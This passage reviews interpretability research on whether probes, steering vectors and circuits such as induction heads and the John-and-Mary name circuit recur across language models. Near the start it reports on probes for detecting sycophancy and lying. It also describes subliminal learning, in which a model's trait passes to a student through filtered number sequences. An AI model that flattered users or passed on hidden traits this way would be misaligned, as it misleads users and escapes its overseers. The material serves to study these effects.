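*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for five types of truth and for forms of dishonesty such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for the five types of truth worked on one another's examples. Probes trained on sycophancy did not work on those examples, and a probe for one unusual kind of lying did worse than guessing. The results were similar in a smaller Llama model. These failures happened within a single model, so when a truthfulness probe fails after being moved to another model, the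 cause may not be the difference between the models.

In *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, the probe directions for sycophancy and other kinds of untruth were more alike than in the chat versions. Assistant training therefore seems to separate the representation of sycophancy from that of other falsehoods. A researcher who developed a truthfulness probe on a base model could overestimate how well it would detect sycophancy in the chat version.

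Some probes are less sensitive. Armstrong and colleagues moved tools in both directions between base and instruction-tuned models, using a map fitted on suitable prompts. The sentiment and misconception tools recovered 93% to 101% of the native effect, and the tool for science questions recovered 61% to 92%.

Steering vectors may transfer poorly even between closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied a direction that controlled cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates, in an instruction-tuned model. It did not transfer cleanly to a model with the same architecture that was trained to imitate a reasoning model's step-by-step answers. A safety team would therefore have to retest a steering vector on the next version of a model, even if the architecture stayed the same.

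### A trait hidden in numbers

Unlike the transplants described so far, *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, seems to depend on structure that models don't have in common. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

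Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only between models with the same or closely matching starting weights. The link between these numbers and cats therefore seems to be an accident of one set of weights. If it came from ordinary text, a student from another family should have learned it too, having been trained on much the same text. The finding is evidence against a very strong version of the data-constraint argument, in which natural data determines everything about a model's representations.

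However, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complex it can be. In one experiment, where the trait was a love of wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 22.0% after training at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, subliminal learning disappeared.

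The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The 50.4% came from tests with the same system prompt as in training, and removing that prompt for testing reduced the figure to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

Matching weights are therefore not enough for a trait to pass, which weakens the comparison between families. When the trait fails to pass between two different models, the cause could be their weights, the rank or the prompt. The successful cases still show that a model can contain associations that we would not expect from its training text.

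## Whether the circuits found in one model recur in others

A successful transplant is evidence that two models represent something in compatible ways, but not that they compute with it in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly points out that features describe hidden states in isolation, whereas much of a model's behaviour comes from components in several layers acting together. Researchers look for circuits to explain that behaviour.

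Two models can share features without sharing circuits because there is often more than one way to compute the same thing. Suppose two models both represent whether statement a is true and whether statement b is true, and must output whether exactly one is true. Model A could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Model B could check for "a without b" and for "b without a". Their inputs and outputs would match, but a researcher who looked for "both are true" in model B might not find it. The Clock and Pizza networks are a real example, since they add in different ways.

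Researchers usually find circuits in language models by *patching*. They run the model on a prompt and on an altered prompt that calls for a different answer, then replace one component's output in the first run with its output from the altered run. If the answer changes, the component matters for the task. They can also patch a single connection between two components. A circuit is *faithful* if the model behaves much as usual when everything outside the circuit is patched.

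### The induction circuit

The best-supported case of a recurring circuit in language models is the *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and then reaches "Ada" again, the circuit makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. It consists of two *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, it works as follows:

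1. A *previous-token head* copies information from each token to the one after it. The hidden state at "Lovelace" now includes the fact that "Ada" came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Ada", an *induction head* attends to the token that followed "Ada" last time, which is "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position and raises its logit.

The induction head relies on information that the previous-token head has already moved, so one-layer models don't form this circuit. The circuit also works on random tokens, which means it does more than look up common phrases.

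Training a model to predict the next word favors induction heads because ordinary text repeats itself. A surname, technical term or variable name that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and induction heads can predict it even if the model rarely saw it in training. This reduces error on texts about almost any subject. The statistics of the training text also seem to affect when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that they form more slowly when contexts are longer. It also cites earlier experiments in which *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better, depended on items appearing in clusters, as words do in natural language.

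*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, during a short period when in-context learning also improved sharply. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational, and researchers still disagree about it.

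Even when a task requires an induction circuit, chance can affect which version forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer, with one head per layer, trained on a task that only an induction circuit can solve. Three induction circuits competed during training, and which one formed depended on the random starting point. The researchers restricted training to seven quantities that describe these circuits, so the result might differ in ordinary training.

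### Induction without attention heads

Mamba has no attention heads, but it can still continue repeated sequences. Wang and colleagues patched Mamba-130M to find out how. They gave it sequences in which a token A is followed by B, and A later appears again. The memory in layer 17 had by far the largest effect on whether the model predicted B.

Information about A and B enters this memory through a *convolution*, a step that mixes each token with the few tokens just before it. Like a transformer, Mamba combines neighbouring tokens, stores the result, and retrieves it when A reappears. But Mamba usually combines A and B one token after B, whereas a transformer does so at B's position. Wang and colleagues don't know the reason for this delay, which Mamba doesn't in principle need. They saw signs of the same delay in a preliminary look at another task.

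This is good evidence that the same algorithm can recur in a different architecture, although the comparison was only qualitative. The details differed, so a researcher who used the transformer circuit as a guide and patched Mamba's memory only at B's position could miss the mechanism.

### What counts as the same circuit

Whether Mamba and a transformer have the same circuit depends on the respects in which they have to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which components of two models can correspond:

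- *Function:* they do the same job, wherever they are.
- *Position:* they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Development:* they form at a similar point in training.
- *Relation:* they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- *Configuration:* they correspond to the same region or geometric structure in the models' weights or activations.

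Trott considers a match in function the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same, but argues that matches in other respects should make us more confident that they are. Induction heads in different transformers have the same function, form at similar points in training and interact with other components in similar ways. They also tend to be at similar relative depths.

Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads, using nine seeds each of four Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on sentences from ten English stories and gave each head the score

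R = [1/(n − 1)] Σ A(i, i − 1), summing from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives, at token i, to the token just before. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

The heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to the highest-scoring head in each of the 36 models, explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and to a higher peak.

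The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and the layers differed even more between models of different sizes. A researcher who has found a previous-token head in one Pythia model should therefore expect to find one in another, but will have to search for it.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions. All 36 models also came from one family and learned from the same text, so we can't tell from this test whether the common timing comes from the text or from the design and training the models share.

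### Retraining the same model

Previous-token heads are simple, and other heads may recur less reliably. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) retrained 26 small GPT-style designs from different seeds, 50 times each for designs with two to eight layers and five times each for those with twelve. For each head, it found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. A head's *stability* is the average similarity of these best matches across runs.

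Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts. Because attention is never negative, even unrelated heads usually score above zero, and taking the best match raises the score further, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur.

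Heads in the deeper models also became substantially more stable when Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which handles weight decay differently. The models' ability to predict text barely changed, so two models can learn equally well from the same data but differ in how reliably their heads recur. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed into it, which would help explain why the models' outputs are similar. However, they measured the residual stream with CKA, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for the heads.

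Other comparisons between seeds had similar results. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small language model, and some unexplained differences. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained to match brackets. One seed was about as accurate as the others on distant brackets, but its attention specialised in a different layer, and the researchers called its circuit qualitatively different.

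### Working out who received the drink

Researchers found a slightly more complicated circuit in GPT-2 Small for continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They described a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Some heads detect the repeated name, *inhibition heads* reduce attention to it, and *name-mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.

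Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. The algorithm stayed stable, although individual heads changed function. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. At each step of the algorithm, the expected heads generally accounted for over half of the measured effect, and for more than 70% at the final step.

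The circuits also differed between models. The larger models' circuits had *duplicate-token heads*, which detect repeated words, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not. *Copy-suppression heads*, which make words that have already appeared less likely, helped the Pythia models choose the right name but made GPT-2 Small's answer worse on the same task.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that we can learn something about larger models from circuits in small ones. Their evidence supports this for simple tasks within one model family. They warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

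#### When the described algorithm should fail

Even in GPT-2 Small, the three-step description is incomplete. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" to the prompt, just before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so discarding repeated names would leave no name to output. The model still chose "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time.

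The table shows how much, on average, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's. For the longer prompts, the researchers also searched for a new circuit.

| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the whole model on the longer prompts only because of how the circuit was tested. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the signals on every path outside it with average values. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only name with a path to the heads that detect repeats, so the test cuts off the repeated "Mary" and leaves the circuit with only "John" to suppress.

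The new circuits are better evidence of how the model does the task. They contain all the original circuit's heads and its 110 connections, plus 10 more connections in one case and 20 in the other, which carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary". The components therefore generalise well, but the description of what they do needs correcting. If a researcher checked a second model using only the original prompts, both models could seem to follow an algorithm that neither follows exactly.

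### Arithmetic across models

Some studies of arithmetic have also found recurring patterns. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written as symbols, code and word problems in Llama models with about one, three and eight billion parameters. In each model, a linear probe could read the answer from a late layer in every format. The components shared by all three formats were necessary and sufficient for the arithmetic.

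*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) covers a wider range of models and tokenizers. It found that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer, independently and in parallel. The paper contrasts this with an account of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which one pathway estimates the answer's rough size and another computes its last digit. Both accounts include a separate mechanism for the last digit. They differ on the rest of the answer, possibly because of how researchers described the models rather than how the models work.

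### Many circuits for one network

We can't tell whether a difference between two circuits is real without knowing how much the result can vary within one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the "exactly one is true" function from the start of this section.

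Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that implemented them. Both algorithms passed a strict causal test, in 159 places altogether.

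As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer solutions may apply to explanations of a network as well as to its representations. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

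If two researchers study exact copies of the XOR network and each picks one of the 85 circuits at random, they have only a 1 in 85 chance of picking the same one, and could easily conclude that the copies work differently. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, because when each circuit has hundreds of interpretations, two networks that work differently might both fit the same description.

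#### The same ambiguity in language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, as an induction circuit does. They used words from four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automated search three times on each model, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections one by one if removing them hardly changes the output.

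In the table, *overlap* is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same frequency range | Overlap, different frequency ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Rare and common words seem to use different circuits, but most of the difference also appears when researchers repeat the search for circuits on words of similar frequency. The circuits also did much the same thing, and in models above 70 million parameters, the connections that most frequency ranges shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, which are the part of the circuit researchers understand best, were the most stable, and nearly all of them appeared in every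 range's circuit.

The method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The search found circuits that differed in structure and function.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the ambiguity. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, not just the connections the search selected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Comparisons of whole heads, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, can therefore be evidence that two models use the same kinds of head, but not that they use the same connections.

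Some circuit searches are more repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 when the researchers repeated their search, with other seeds and examples, for a circuit that represents whether something is alive. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes two attempts, with different seeds, to break down a small transformer's weights into the parts that matter for two short prompts. Both found essentially the same mechanism. Repeatability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique, because a method could pick the same one of many valid circuits every time.

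#### What this means for comparing models

The number of components that two circuits share is also a poor measure of whether they do the same thing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, with one search method, circuits for any two of the six tasks it tested in Gemma 2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for logic puzzles and for the John-and-Mary task were identical. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 for variants of a single task. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first paper counted components and the second counted connections. Still, unrelated tasks can evidently have very similar circuits by one measure, while versions of one task have quite different circuits by another.

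A comparison between models therefore needs a baseline for how much circuits overlap across repeated searches of the same model, just as comparisons of SAE latents need a within-model baseline. If circuits from two models overlapped by 0.39 after researchers matched up the heads, they would overlap as much as circuits from repeated searches of Pythia-1.4B alone. Running each model's circuit on the full range of prompts would also help, since circuits that look different may do the same job.

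Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of one network may be acceptable if they all let us predict and control it. This is reasonable if we only care about that network, but explanations that fit it equally well can lead to different predictions about another. Both accounts of XOR give the right outputs, but they imply different intermediate steps to look for in a new model. Sun and Toneva's test does not require choosing between such accounts, because it compares the hidden states of many variants of each network instead of a single circuit.
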